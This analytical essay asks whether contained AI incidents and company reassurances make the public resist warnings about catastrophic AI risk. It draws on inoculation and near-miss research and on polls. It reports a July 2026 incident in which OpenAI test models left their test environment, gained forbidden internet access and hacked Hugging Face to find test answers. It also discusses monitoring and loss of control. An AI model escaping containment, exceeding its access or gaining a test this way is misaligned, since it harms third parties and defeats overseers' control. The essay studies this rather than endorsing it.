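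The hurricane experiments come closer to a test of resistance than an opinion poll does, because participants faced a new danger after learning of an earlier one. They had the same information about the risk as everyone else and acted on it less. But the researchers compared people's final decisions, and a person could decide to stay at home for either of two reasons. They might have felt safer before reading the forecast, or they might have felt equally at risk but given the forecast less weight. Only the second would be resistance in McGuire's sense, and the final decision doesn't distinguish between them.

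Reminding people of the harm a near miss could have caused should separate the two explanations for their calm. A vivid reminder should restore concern in people who were calm because the good outcome made the danger feel remote, as mention of damage did in the 2015 experiment. It should make less difference to people who were calm because they had a good answer to the warning.

The two effects may also spread differently. A near miss involving a chatbot could make other chatbot failures feel less dangerous, but there is little reason to expect it to give people an answer to arguments about systems far more capable than any chatbot. *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events*, which combined a field study with two laboratory studies, found that people's concern about a particular type of attack faded faster than their concern about terrorism in general, and that new attempts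 revived the general concern. If people think about AI in the same way, they might stop worrying about escapes from test environments within months but still worry about AI in general.

### When it is reasonable to be reassured

Sandman explains that whether it is reasonable to become calmer after a near miss depends on what people already know. A safety engineer knows roughly how often a faulty valve leads to a near miss and how often it leads to an explosion, so more near misses mean that an explosion is more likely. Workers who don't know this ratio can reasonably conclude that an explosion is less likely, because the valve has failed many times and the tank has never exploded. Even specialists don't know the ratio for catastrophic AI risk. No AI catastrophe has occurred, so nobody can calculate how many near misses to expect for each one.

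Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes it possible to work out what someone should conclude. Let H be the claim that a catastrophic loss of control over AI is plausible, and E a piece of evidence. Then:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

P(E) is the overall probability of seeing the evidence, whether or not H is true. The table uses invented figures for someone who starts by giving H a probability of 0.30, then hears that a model has escaped, and later that engineers have contained it.

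| News | Probability of the news if H is true | Probability of the news if H is false | Belief in H afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 0.30 |
| A model escapes | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.46 |
| Engineers contain it | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.32 |

Suppose someone starts with a 0.30 probability that H is true, and that an escape has a probability of 0.8 if H is true and 0.4 if it is false. News of the escape raises their estimate to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.28), or about 0.46. Containment is less likely if H is true, so learning that the incident was contained lowers the estimate to about 0.32. A poll would find that the incident had barely changed this person's view, even though they had rationally treated both pieces of news as evidence.

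The result depends heavily on how the engineers contained the model. If they found it by luck, and that luck was equally likely whether or not H is true, containment is no evidence about H and the estimate should stay at 0.46. If a tested safeguard stopped the model at once, someone might give that outcome a probability of 0.3 if H is true and 0.9 if H is false. The estimate would then fall to 0.22, which is lower than it was before the escape. These two cases correspond to the vulnerable and resilient readings, so people who disagree about an incident may be disagreeing about facts that an investigation could settle.

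Small differences also add up over repeated incidents. If ten such incidents each provided independent evidence, the estimate should rise from 0.30 to about 0.55 with the figures in the table, but fall below 0.01 with the more reassuring figures for containment. Real incidents would rarely be independent, since developers use similar models and safeguards, so neither result is a sensible forecast. Still, people could reason correctly from the same series of contained escapes and become either more or less worried.

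We would have to see how this person responds to a later argument to know whether the incident had inoculated them. Suppose a strong argument for H would triple the odds of H (the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false) for anyone who weighs it normally. Someone who had never heard of the incident would go from a probability of 0.30 to 0.56. The person in the table would go from 0.32 to 0.59, which is nearly the same change and so no sign of inoculation. If the incident had made them resist the argument, they might raise their odds by only 50%, and go from 0.32 to 0.42.

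Measuring inoculation by subtracting probabilities can mislead here. Someone reassured by a contained escape might lower their estimate of H to 0.10. An argument that triples their odds would then raise it to 0.25, an increase of 0.15, compared with 0.26 for someone unaware of the incident. The smaller increase would look like resistance, even though both people gave the argument the same weight. Researchers who ask for probabilities could avoid this error by comparing changes in odds.

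Even a weaker response measured this way could be justified. If the argument relies mainly on the escape, someone who has already taken the escape into account should not count it twice.

### Whether a warning shot would work

The difficulty of interpreting incidents is central to a debate among people who want stronger controls on AI. Some expect a warning shot to persuade governments and the public. Others think this hope is misplaced, including Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence.

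One objection is that an event can only warn people who already have some idea what it would mean, and is likely to confuse everyone else. Suppose an AI system that schedules ambulances starts withholding them from remote villages to improve its average response time. Each village might blame staff shortages or bad roads, and by the time an investigator found the cause, most people would have settled on another explanation. Campaigners who make this objection conclude that they should explain the danger to the public now, so that people recognise a warning when it comes.

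*Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* found that people struggle to judge how close an attack came to succeeding without other attempts to compare it with, and that their judgments depend on which comparisons they have in mind. Dillon argues that facts about probability and cost may not be enough to make people act, and that the story told with those facts also matters. Knowing beforehand what a close call with AI would look like should therefore help people interpret one.

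It is unclear how much it would help to present a contained AI incident as a warning. Sandman advises anyone who wants a near miss to serve as a warning to show first that near misses of that kind regularly turn into accidents. A campaigner can show this for texting while driving, but for AI catastrophe would have to rely on a theoretical argument, and people who accept that argument are already worried. An incident might therefore make them more worried but do little to persuade anyone else.

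Another objection is that AI companies would present a disaster as a reason to continue. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon. Developers might reply that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into ignoring its safety rules, developers might argue that a more intelligent model would have noticed the trick.

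Findings on resilient near misses suggest that such a reply could succeed after a harmless incident, because people are already inclined to find a good outcome reassuring. It should be less likely to succeed after a disaster with many victims, which is no longer a near miss. But the developers in this example propose a different way to deal with the danger rather than denying it. We can't infer from the hurricane experiments whether people would agree with them, because everyone in those experiments knew that the precautions were insurance and evacuation. With AI, some people think the right precaution is to stop building more capable systems, while others think it is to build them faster than a rival.

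Yudkowsky and Soares cite the COVID-19 pandemic as a shock that led to too little action. Scientists still disagree about whether it began with a laboratory accident, and the two writers take no side, but they argue that even a small chance of this should have been enough to end research that makes viruses more dangerous. As of August 2025, such research continued largely without restriction. Their example of a drastic response is the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Iraq had little to do with the attacks, but some officials already wanted to overthrow its government and used the opportunity. On this view, what people do after an AI disaster will depend mostly on what influential people wanted beforehand. The two cases were chosen to illustrate a point, so they show that a shock can lead to too little action or the wrong action, but not how often.

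The same writers doubt that developers learn much from contained incidents. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line and redesigned the spacecraft. The writers say that when an AI model misbehaves, developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. If this is right, an AI developer's "we fixed it" is weaker evidence of control than the same claim from a rocket engineer. The probabilities in the containment row of the Bayesian example should then be closer together, so the estimate should fall less.

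Some more hopeful campaigners think it won't take a disaster to prompt action. Public concern about AI has grown without one, and job losses or other social effects could add to it. They also say that governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one, and that politicians who realise AI could kill them too will want to act. But the American government responded to early warnings about an atomic bomb by building one, so the nuclear comparison is less encouraging than it sounds.

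Near-miss research gives this group some support. In the 2015 experiment, people who hadn't heard of a near miss took more precautions than those who had heard of a harmless one. If the same is true for AI, warnings may work better before people have seen a series of incidents end well, which is a reason not to wait. But if people act because they feel in danger, as Dillon believes, politicians could accept the argument and still put the problem off. Incidents will also keep happening while awareness grows. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 had few immediate consequences, and each such event gives people another chance to conclude that the system worked.

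Others think a clear warning is unlikely but an ambiguous one is quite possible. Today's models are very capable at some tasks and poor at others, so one might attempt something dangerous and fail because it misjudged its own abilities. Experts would then argue about whether the model intended harm, or intended anything at all, while the public lost interest. These writers want governments and campaigners to decide in advance which events should prompt action and what to do.

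This position fits the near-miss findings better than any other in the debate. After a failed terrorist attack, people gradually came to think that it had been less close to succeeding, which partly explained why they also came to see less risk of similar attacks. *The Perception of Terrorist Events to Improve Risk Communication*, which describes a project at CREATE, an American centre for research on terrorism, adds that seeing a near miss as an almost-disaster encourages precautions "at least initially". If a government waits until the investigation ends to consider its response, most people may no longer remember the event as a close call.

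Planning could also make it easier to agree on what the evidence shows. Before any incident, a developer and its critics might each write down how likely a given safeguard is to stop an escaped model, both if catastrophic loss of control is plausible and if it isn't. This would make it harder for them to change their estimates later to suit the result. If they also agreed in advance which facts would distinguish a working safeguard from luck, the company's own account of the incident would matter less.

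Officials who have prepared to act on ambiguous events risk acting on harmless ones and being ignored the next time. Evidence from hurricanes is somewhat reassuring. In 1996, people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Dillon reports that Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter looked for a cry-wolf effect when Hurricane Fran threatened later that year, and found that the unnecessary evacuation had played only a minor part in people's decisions. But those residents already knew that hurricanes kill people. A government that halted an AI project over an ambiguous escape would be asking the public to accept the halt to avoid a catastrophe that nobody has ever seen.

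## Reassurance after an incident, and how audiences can be prepared to resist it

A reassurance can act as the refutation in inoculation only if it addresses what worried people. Suppose a company announces that one of its models escaped from a test environment through a gap in the network, and adds, "We have fixed it." That answers the fear that the gap is still open, but not the fear that developers can't tell why a model would try to escape, because engineers can close the gap without finding out why the model tried.

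A reassurance works as a refutation only if it states the worrying argument, answers it, and comes from someone the audience believes. "We have fixed it" leaves the argument unstated and answers only part of it.

Companies have a reason not to mention the argument. If a company writes, "Some people will tell you this shows that AI could wipe us out," it may be introducing many readers to the idea. Researchers who study how organisations handle crises have examined this trade-off, though with much milder accusations.

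### How companies have used inoculation

Most of this research concerns messages that companies send before anyone attacks them. *Protecting Against Disinformation* (Boman, 2023) cites a 1995 study of Mobil Oil's issue advertising, which argues for a company's position on a public question instead of selling a product. Burgoon, Pfau and Birk, who ran the study, thought such advertising was a poor way to convert opponents but could help people who already agreed with the company keep their view when they heard the other side. Their experiment supported this, and the advertising also protected the company's credibility.

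Wan and Pfau (2004) tested inoculation as preparation for a crisis. According to *Countering accusations with inoculation* (Einwiller and Johar, 2013), it protected people who already liked the company but had no effect on those who were neutral or negative. Wan and Pfau also warned that supportive messages may work better than inoculation if the crisis never comes. But Boman describes a later study in which inoculation slightly improved a company's image even without a crisis.

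Einwiller and Johar ran an experiment with 136 members of a consumer panel who felt either strongly or weakly connected to a real electronics retailer. Consumer advocates had accused the retailer of advertising bargains without stocking enough of them, and a court had rejected the accusation. Some participants saw an advertisement explaining how the retailer researched demand to keep its shelves full. Others saw the same advertisement with an opening that acknowledged the criticism. Ten days later, everyone read an article containing the accusation. The table shows how far attitudes to the retailer fell on a seven-point scale.

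| Advertisement | People who felt connected | People who did not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| Explanation only | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Criticism, then explanation | 0.52 | 0.23 |

Inoculation helped the people who felt little connection to the retailer. The others didn't need it, because their attitudes barely fell whatever they had read. This seems to contradict Wan and Pfau, but the unconnected group started with an average attitude of about 3.5 out of 7, which is cool towards the retailer rather than hostile.

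It is less clear that naming the criticism caused the smaller fall. The fall of 0.23 was significantly smaller than the 0.96 among people who saw no advertisement, but not significantly smaller than the 0.70 among those who saw only the explanation. Each group had fewer than 30 people. Naming the criticism also prompted people to think of more arguments against the accusation, an average of 1.55 compared with 0.73 after the explanation alone. This is modest evidence that an AI company with a wary public is better off stating the criticism openly than avoiding it.

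An organisation's praise of itself can even backfire. In the experiment reported in *Corporate advertising as inoculation against negative news* (2002), people who initially liked an organisation saw a negative news report about it, and some also saw one of its image advertisements. Those who saw the advertisement ended up liking the organisation less than those who saw only the news.

Einwiller and Johar recommend inoculation only against false accusations. When an accusation is true, they point to "stealing thunder", in which an organisation reveals its own failure before anyone else does. Earlier studies found that this makes the organisation more credible and the crisis seem less severe.

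An AI escape has elements of both kinds of case, because the company can't deny that the model got out but can dispute what people conclude from that. It might therefore do best to announce the escape prominently and then explain why it thinks the alarming conclusion is wrong. Disclosing an escape deep inside a long technical document, as Anthropic did, does little to preempt other people's accounts of it.

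### Who the audience believes

Boman (2021), in *Examining characteristics of prebunking strategies to overcome PR disinformation attacks*, studied a reply from an organisation that people already trusted, an animal charity called the Humane Society of the United States. A group called Humane Watch had made a video accusing the charity of misusing donations. This was a case of "astroturfing", in which an organisation disguises its own campaign as a grassroots movement. In its reply, the charity named the accusation and answered that it had spent $139.1 million on animal protection programmes in 2018.

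Boman showed the video to 965 people recruited online. Among those who saw no reply, attitudes to the charity fell by 23.2 points on a 100-point scale. They fell by 10.4 points among people who read a basic reply beforehand, and by 1.3 among those whose reply also gave details about the attack and told them the decision was theirs. The difference between the two replies was not statistically significant, but attitudes fell significantly less with either reply than with none.

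The charity began with an average rating of about 77 out of 100. AI companies can't count on that much goodwill, since many Americans in the Verasight survey suspected them of putting their own interests first. Boman also cites research suggesting that people usually judge a source by whether it shares their values, rather than evaluating it systematically. If so, someone who thinks AI companies care mostly about winning a race may reject a technically sound explanation of how engineers contained a model. The same explanation from an independent investigator might persuade them, but neither Boman nor Einwiller and Johar tested this, because every reply in their experiments came from the organisation under attack.

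The replies also made the attacker less believable. People who saw no reply rated Humane Watch's credibility at 4.38 out of 7, compared with 3.68 after the basic reply and 3.27 after one with details about the attack. An AI company could similarly draw attention to who funds its critics. People might then discount a warning from those critics but still listen to the same argument from someone else, much as they do when false alarms make them distrust one source.

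The 2023 paper looks more closely at how the replies worked. It covers the 534 people who read either a reply before the video or no reply. The group sizes match those in the 2021 paper, so this appears to be a second analysis of the same experiment rather than independent evidence.

Boman expected the replies to cause reactance, the urge to resist that people feel when someone seems to threaten their freedom to decide. People who had read a reply said they argued more with the video, rating themselves 4.73 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.05 for the others, but they were no angrier about it (4.49 and 4.43). When Boman combined anger and counterarguing into one measure of reactance, replies with details about the attack had a significant direct effect on it, but the basic reply did not. This is a reason to doubt that a short, general reassurance would make people argue much more with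 a later warning, though a specific one might.

### Replying after the event

In most of these studies, people read the defence before the attack. After an AI incident the order is usually reversed, because companies rarely explain how they contain escapes until one has happened. Researchers call a defence that follows an attack "restoration". In McGuire's *Sociometry* experiment, students who read the attack and then a refutation of its arguments ended with an average belief of 12.31 out of 15, compared with 12.16 for those who read the refutation first.

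Boman's 2021 experiment had a similar result. About half of the people who saw a reply read it after the video instead of before. The timing made no significant difference to how much their attitudes to the charity changed, or to how credible they found either organisation. People who read the reply first did rate the charity's reputation slightly higher (4.77 out of 7, compared with 4.61) and were slightly less inclined to share the video (2.56, compared with 2.89). But the whole experiment took about 20 minutes, and a company that takes three weeks to explain an incident may find that people have settled on their own explanation.

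Like AI developers, government agencies want people to believe that they can control a danger. *Using an inoculation message approach to promote public confidence in protective agencies* (2016) reports an experiment with 355 members of a consumer panel. Inoculation before a crisis strengthened their belief that agencies could prevent politically motivated violence and limit its effects. In *Synthesizing Instruction and Inoculation in Tailored Crisis Communication Messages of Self-Efficacy*, Sellnow suggests that two-sided messages sent as recovery begins could also help agencies regain public confidence.

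For the inoculation hypothesis to hold, reassurance must both repair the damage from an incident and protect people against the next argument. To test for that protection, researchers have to attack the belief a second time.

### What a second attack does

Ivanov, Pfau and Parker (2009), in *Can Inoculation Withstand Multiple Attacks?*, did this with 433 business students who thought well of cars or television sets made in Japan or the United States. Some students read a refutational defence of the products, and others read a supportive one. Two weeks later, everyone read an attack on the products' quality. A third group then read a restoration message, which reviewed the attack and refuted claims against the products. A control group read no defence. Another two weeks later, everyone read a second attack.

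Before any of this, the students' average opinion was 5.74 on a seven-point scale. The table shows where each group finished.

| Defence | Opinion after the second attack |
|---|---|
| Refutational, before the first attack | 5.37 |
| Supportive, before the first attack | 4.81 |
| Restoration, after the first attack | 4.81 |
| None | 3.38 |

Inoculation weakened a little between the attacks. Among the 182 inoculated students who gave their opinion both times, their average opinion score fell from 5.73 to 5.46, and they came up with fewer arguments. Inoculation still protected students better than any alternative. Whether the second attack repeated the first or used different material made no significant difference, although both were about the quality of the same products.

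The restoration group is the closest match to the public after an AI incident. These students faced a challenge, read a reply to it, and faced another challenge two weeks later. They finished 1.43 points above the students who had no defence, so the reply helped. But they finished below the inoculated students, despite having read their defence more recently. Perhaps the first challenge had already changed their minds and the reply only partly changed them back.

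Even this result doesn't show that an incident followed by reassurance would inoculate anyone, because every student read the first attack. The control group resembles people who hear about an AI incident but not the reassurance. Testing whether the incident and reassurance together leave people more resistant than if nothing had happened would require a group that received only the second attack. Ivanov and colleagues recommend adding such a group, because without one they couldn't tell whether the first attack had acted as a booster by giving students practice in defending their opinion. They also couldn't tell whether protection weakened because of the second attack or because two more weeks had passed.

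If a series of AI incidents followed the same pattern, each new challenge would slightly weaken the protection without destroying it. But a second escape would also be new evidence about whether the first reassurance was right, whereas no television set broke down between the sessions to provide similar evidence.

How much harm a second escape did would depend on what the company had said after the first. If it had said "This cannot happen again", another escape would prove it wrong. If it had said that it expected some models to get out of their test environments, and had explained how it would detect and stop them, a second escape that it quickly detected would fit that explanation and might even strengthen it. But the more cautious statement is probably less comforting on the day, so a company that wants the headlines to stop has an incentive to promise that there will be no more escapes,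 even though that promise is easier to break.

### Warning people about the reassurance

People can also learn to resist an inoculation message. Researchers call this metainoculation. Before people read the message, someone warns them that it is an attempt to influence how they respond to later arguments. *Inoculation Theory*, a short review, notes that researchers have used inoculation against "even inoculation itself". Banas and Miller (2013) tested the idea with messages meant to protect people against conspiracy propaganda, and found that the messages gave less protection to people who had been warned about them.

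Safety advocates could use the same method against a company's reassurance. They might say, "After the next escape, the company will tell you it contained the model. Ask whether the same safeguard would stop a model that knew about it and was trying to get around it." Someone who remembers this will notice if the company's statement doesn't answer the question.

Advocates would have to give this warning before an incident is announced, because companies often reveal an incident and explain it in the same announcement. A later warning would be an ordinary rebuttal of the company's statement. It might still work, if Boman's results on timing apply here too.

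Advocates can also help people tell a good reassurance from a poor one by pointing out what a typical statement leaves unanswered. A company that had tested its safeguard on a model trying to evade it could give a good one. If advocates say only that companies always lie after an incident, people will have just as much reason to reject a true explanation as a false one. Prebunking researchers similarly debate whether their interventions teach people to tell true claims from false ones or just make them suspicious of both.

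A successful metainoculation warning can at most remove any resistance to arguments about catastrophic risk that a reassurance would have created, so advocates still have to make a good case. A company could also prepare people for the advocates' warning by predicting that campaigners will dismiss anything it says, and audiences who hear both sides do this may stop listening to either.

### Using small failures to teach caution

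Small AI failures might also protect the belief that people should check what AI systems tell them. In *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, Komissarov (2026) proposes that students learn this by experiencing such failures, because telling them that AI makes mistakes isn't enough. Komissarov was responding to an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, in which Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that the assistant was distorting users' beliefs or making their decisions for them. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm, so they can't be relied on to notice it.

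The proposal has three stages. At first, students are impressed by AI and trust it too much. Then it makes an error that matters to them, such as inventing a source that they then cite. Finally, they learn to judge when to accept an answer, when to check it and when to consult a human expert. In Komissarov's account, the failure is the weakened virus, and the frustration it causes is the threat that motivates people to defend themselves.

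The analogy fits better if the belief to protect is that AI answers need checking. The challenge to that belief is an answer that seems too good to need checking, and the AI's failure refutes that challenge. When a model escapes from its developer, by contrast, the failure is the challenge, and the refutation comes from whoever explains that it was harmless. An AI failure can therefore serve as either the challenge or the refutation in inoculation, depending on which belief we are trying to protect. The course is meant to teach students a skill, and Komissarov also acknowledges that most of them don't begin with a settled belief for it to defend.

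The evidence so far comes from one programming course with 57 students, which Komissarov taught with an AI voice agent as co-instructor. The paper describes two students. One let an AI system design a whole application, which then failed during a live demonstration. The student called the experience "humiliating" and afterwards designed the structure of each program, using AI only for individual functions. The other asked an AI system about a statistical method and received lavish praise, but a classmate immediately spotted a basic error. That student began asking "what's wrong with this approach?" before asking for approval.

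Both stories are plausible, but neither shows that inoculation occurred. The course had no control group and no established measure of how well students judged when to trust AI. Komissarov made the observations informally, knowing what the theory predicted, and describes the idea as empirically untested in this field. The students may have become more careful because they gained experience in the course. Nobody tested whether they could later resist an unfamiliar kind of persuasive but wrong answer.

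Komissarov also suggests that the same skills could help people judge what others say about AI, whether to promote it or to warn against it. If so, such a course might help students see what a company's reassurance leaves out and spot weak arguments for catastrophe. It need not make them more worried about catastrophic risk, since a programmer who has learned to test every function an AI system writes may still be confident that the system's developer can switch it off.

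## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and public opinion afterwards

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is the closest thing so far to a public test of the inoculation hypothesis. Within about two months, Americans could read about an AI incident, then the company's reassurance, then warnings from the heads of AI companies that the technology might kill everyone.

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack when the models left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before it knew whose AI was responsible, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the models were its own (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). People first believed that one or two AI agents had carried out the attack, but METR,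 a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, later counted roughly 700 (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

### How people explained the breach

OpenAI's first statement mixed alarm with reassurance. OpenAI (2026) called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident" and expected similar ones to become more common. It said the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving a test, and that it had run them without some of its usual safeguards to measure what they could do. It promised stricter controls, an investigation with Hugging Face and a technical report. A week later it added that it had locked away the unreleased prototype involved. It also said that no model due for release had taken part, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, had been involved.

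This explanation might reassure someone who worries that an ordinary chatbot will start attacking companies, because ordinary chatbots run with the safeguards on. It offers little reassurance to someone who thinks safeguards will stop working once AI systems are capable enough.

By late August the company sounded less reassuring. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the breach a "warning shot" that "should never have occurred", but also gave reasons for confidence. OpenAI's current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. In later tests, running the models with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold.

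In McGuire's *Sociometry* experiment, combining an objection to a belief with an answer and further reasons for the belief halved the damage from novel arguments. McGuire's messages never conceded the objection, but OpenAI wrote that its models were reaching a level that "could allow for real loss of control". People who read the August statement saw OpenAI agree with much of what its critics were saying, while those who stopped following the story in July had heard it explain a fault.

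They could also see how little OpenAI had noticed at the time. Hugging Face's own security team detected and stopped the intrusion on its systems. OpenAI acknowledged that one of its teams had seen models gaining forbidden internet access in late May, and that it had not connected its models to the breach until 20 July. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated independently, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. These details invite what Dillon calls the "vulnerable" reading of a near miss, in which people conclude that the system barely coped.

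Some commentators rejected the idea of a rogue AI without defending OpenAI. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins called the disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" and accused the company of being "completely reckless". Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, objected that the phrase "going rogue" shifted blame from the company to the model. Heather Ceylan, head of information security at the software company Box, found the story "a little too clean" because it made both companies look good. Jake Williams, a security researcher, told Fortune that the cause was probably a control failure in OpenAI's testing lab.

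If the breach resulted from ordinary negligence, a more careful company could have contained these models. That supports the belief that people can control AI but undermines the belief that they are doing so now. Someone persuaded by Hutchins might resist the argument that no safeguard could hold a very capable system, but be more open to the argument that companies in a hurry won't build good enough ones.

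The accusation of a publicity stunt could make people resist a wider range of warnings, because people can make it about anything alarming that an AI company says. Someone who has decided that OpenAI exaggerates what its models can do in order to sell them can dismiss its next warning without examining it. This reaction is closer to the distrust that follows false alarms than to inoculation.

In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the journalist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, collected dismissive replies from users of the social network Bluesky. Some called the breach marketing. Others argued that software has no intentions, or that the models were imitating hacker stories from their training data. Newton answered that OpenAI was unlikely to gain more from the publicity than it lost by failing to control its models, that models trained to reach objectives can do damage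 whether or not we say they have intentions, and that it would be more worrying if AI were acting out science fiction.

Newton thinks such replies are "invitations to stop thinking about AI". If so, they don't work the way McGuire proposed, which was that a refuted challenge makes people think harder about their belief. A stock answer could still make someone resistant, because a person who has settled on "software has no intentions" may use it against every later argument about AI, including those that don't depend on intentions. But Newton was describing hostile replies on one social network, which are weak evidence of how common these views are.

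People who had long warned about losing control of AI saw the breach as confirming their predictions. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, called it a "wake-up call to take loss of control seriously" in Fortune's report. Peter Wallich, a former member of the British government's AI Security Institute, said people had often dismissed such warnings as science fiction. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the breach was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

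People who heard these commentators but not OpenAI's explanation received a challenge without a refutation. So did people who saw only a headline, such as the one from the television station ABC7 reporting that OpenAI's technology had "acted on its own" in an unprecedented hack.

The breach quickly got attention in Washington. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who had already been campaigning for AI regulation, called it "extremely alarming" and demanded mandatory independent testing. Two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, doubted that the breach alone would lead to regulation and thought it mattered more as the latest of several alarms.

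### Polls from before and after the disclosure

In August the Pew Research Center (2026) released a survey in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. Its interviews ended on 28 June, before the incident, so it provides a baseline for judging later changes. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) shows that the overall figure had hardly changed since 2023, but that among adults under 30 it had risen from 39% to 55% in two years. If young people were more worried in the autumn, that may have been a continuation of this trend rather than a response to the incident.

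*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (Rutgers University, 2026) reports on a Rutgers survey that began before OpenAI's disclosure and ended after it. Several more polls followed in September. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) covers one for the news outlet Politico, *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) covers one by Reuters and the polling company Ipsos, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) covers one by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The most widely quoted figure, that 73% of Americans are concerned about a threat to human survival, comes from *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

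| Poll | Interviews (2026) | Sample | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 adults | How does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel? | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, 37% equally both |
| Rutgers | 5 July–1 August | 5,154 people, online | Are you confident that AI will act in the public interest? | 46% confident |
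| Politico | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults, online | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 adults, online | What impact is AI having on society? | 39% negative, 11% positive |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults, online and by telephone | How fast is AI developing in the US? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
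| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September | Adults nationwide | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 25% not so or not at all |

Similarly, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow development but not stop it.

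These figures alone don't show whether opinion changed after July. Pew's 52% in June and AP-NORC's 64% in September came from different questions, so the gap doesn't mean that concern rose by 12 points. Someone can think AI is developing too fast and still be equally excited and concerned about it. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five recent surveys and found that many people chose a middle answer when there was one, which reduced the share with a positive view. Every survey had more negative answers than positive ones, so the general mood is clear even though the exact figures depend on the wording.

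Quinnipiac asked Americans the same question before and after the incident. In March 2026, 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September 53% did, a difference well within the margin of error. eMarketer's *US Consumers Are Generally Concerned and Not Very Excited About AI* (2026) gives that margin as 3.3 points for the March poll of 1,397 adults. The big change came between April 2025 and March 2026, when the figure rose by 11 points, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

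In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% of respondents said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since the question was first asked in March. Both polls came after the breach. If the August sample was about as large as the September one, the margin of error on the change is about 4 points, so the 3-point rise could be chance. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which reports a poll from 18 to 21 September, also points to growing concern. The safest reading is that Americans were already worried before July, stayed worried, and perhaps became somewhat more so.

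In the Rutgers survey, overall confidence in AI barely moved from its level in late 2024, but it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The share of people who felt angry about AI grew from 19% to 30% over the same period. Most of this period came before the breach, so we can't attribute these changes to it.

A better comparison may soon be possible. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July, finishing two days before OpenAI's disclosure, and repeated many questions from its spring survey. If it asks them again, the June and July results will be recent enough to limit the influence of older trends on the comparison.

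### What the warnings in September tested

None of these polls was designed to measure resistance to warnings, but in September the public heard warnings similar to the strong attack in McGuire's experiments. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for slower development of advanced AI. One researcher left Anthropic over fears that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. Evan Hubinger, a scientist there, put the chance of such a catastrophe in the next decade at more than 10%. According to Reuters, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight.

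The polls count against the idea that the breach and OpenAI's reassurance strongly inoculated the public as a whole. If they had, we would expect most people to have dismissed these warnings. In the Politico poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they were saying, and 26% thought it was marketing. People who wanted to pause development outnumbered those who wanted to continue by 48% to 31%. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slower development would be a good thing and 13% a bad one.

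The three-point rise that Reuters and Ipsos found between August and September doesn't rule out a weaker inoculation effect. The rise resembles D, the change in belief after an attack, for people who had already been exposed to the incident. To calculate an inoculation effect, we would also need D for people who had not. Without it, the polls fit either inoculation or sensitisation, in which exposure makes people more responsive to warnings. Suppose the same warnings would have raised the figure from 36% to 44% in a country where nobody had heard of the breach. The breach would then have prevented most of the loss of confidence. If the warnings would have raised it only to 37% there, the breach made people more responsive.

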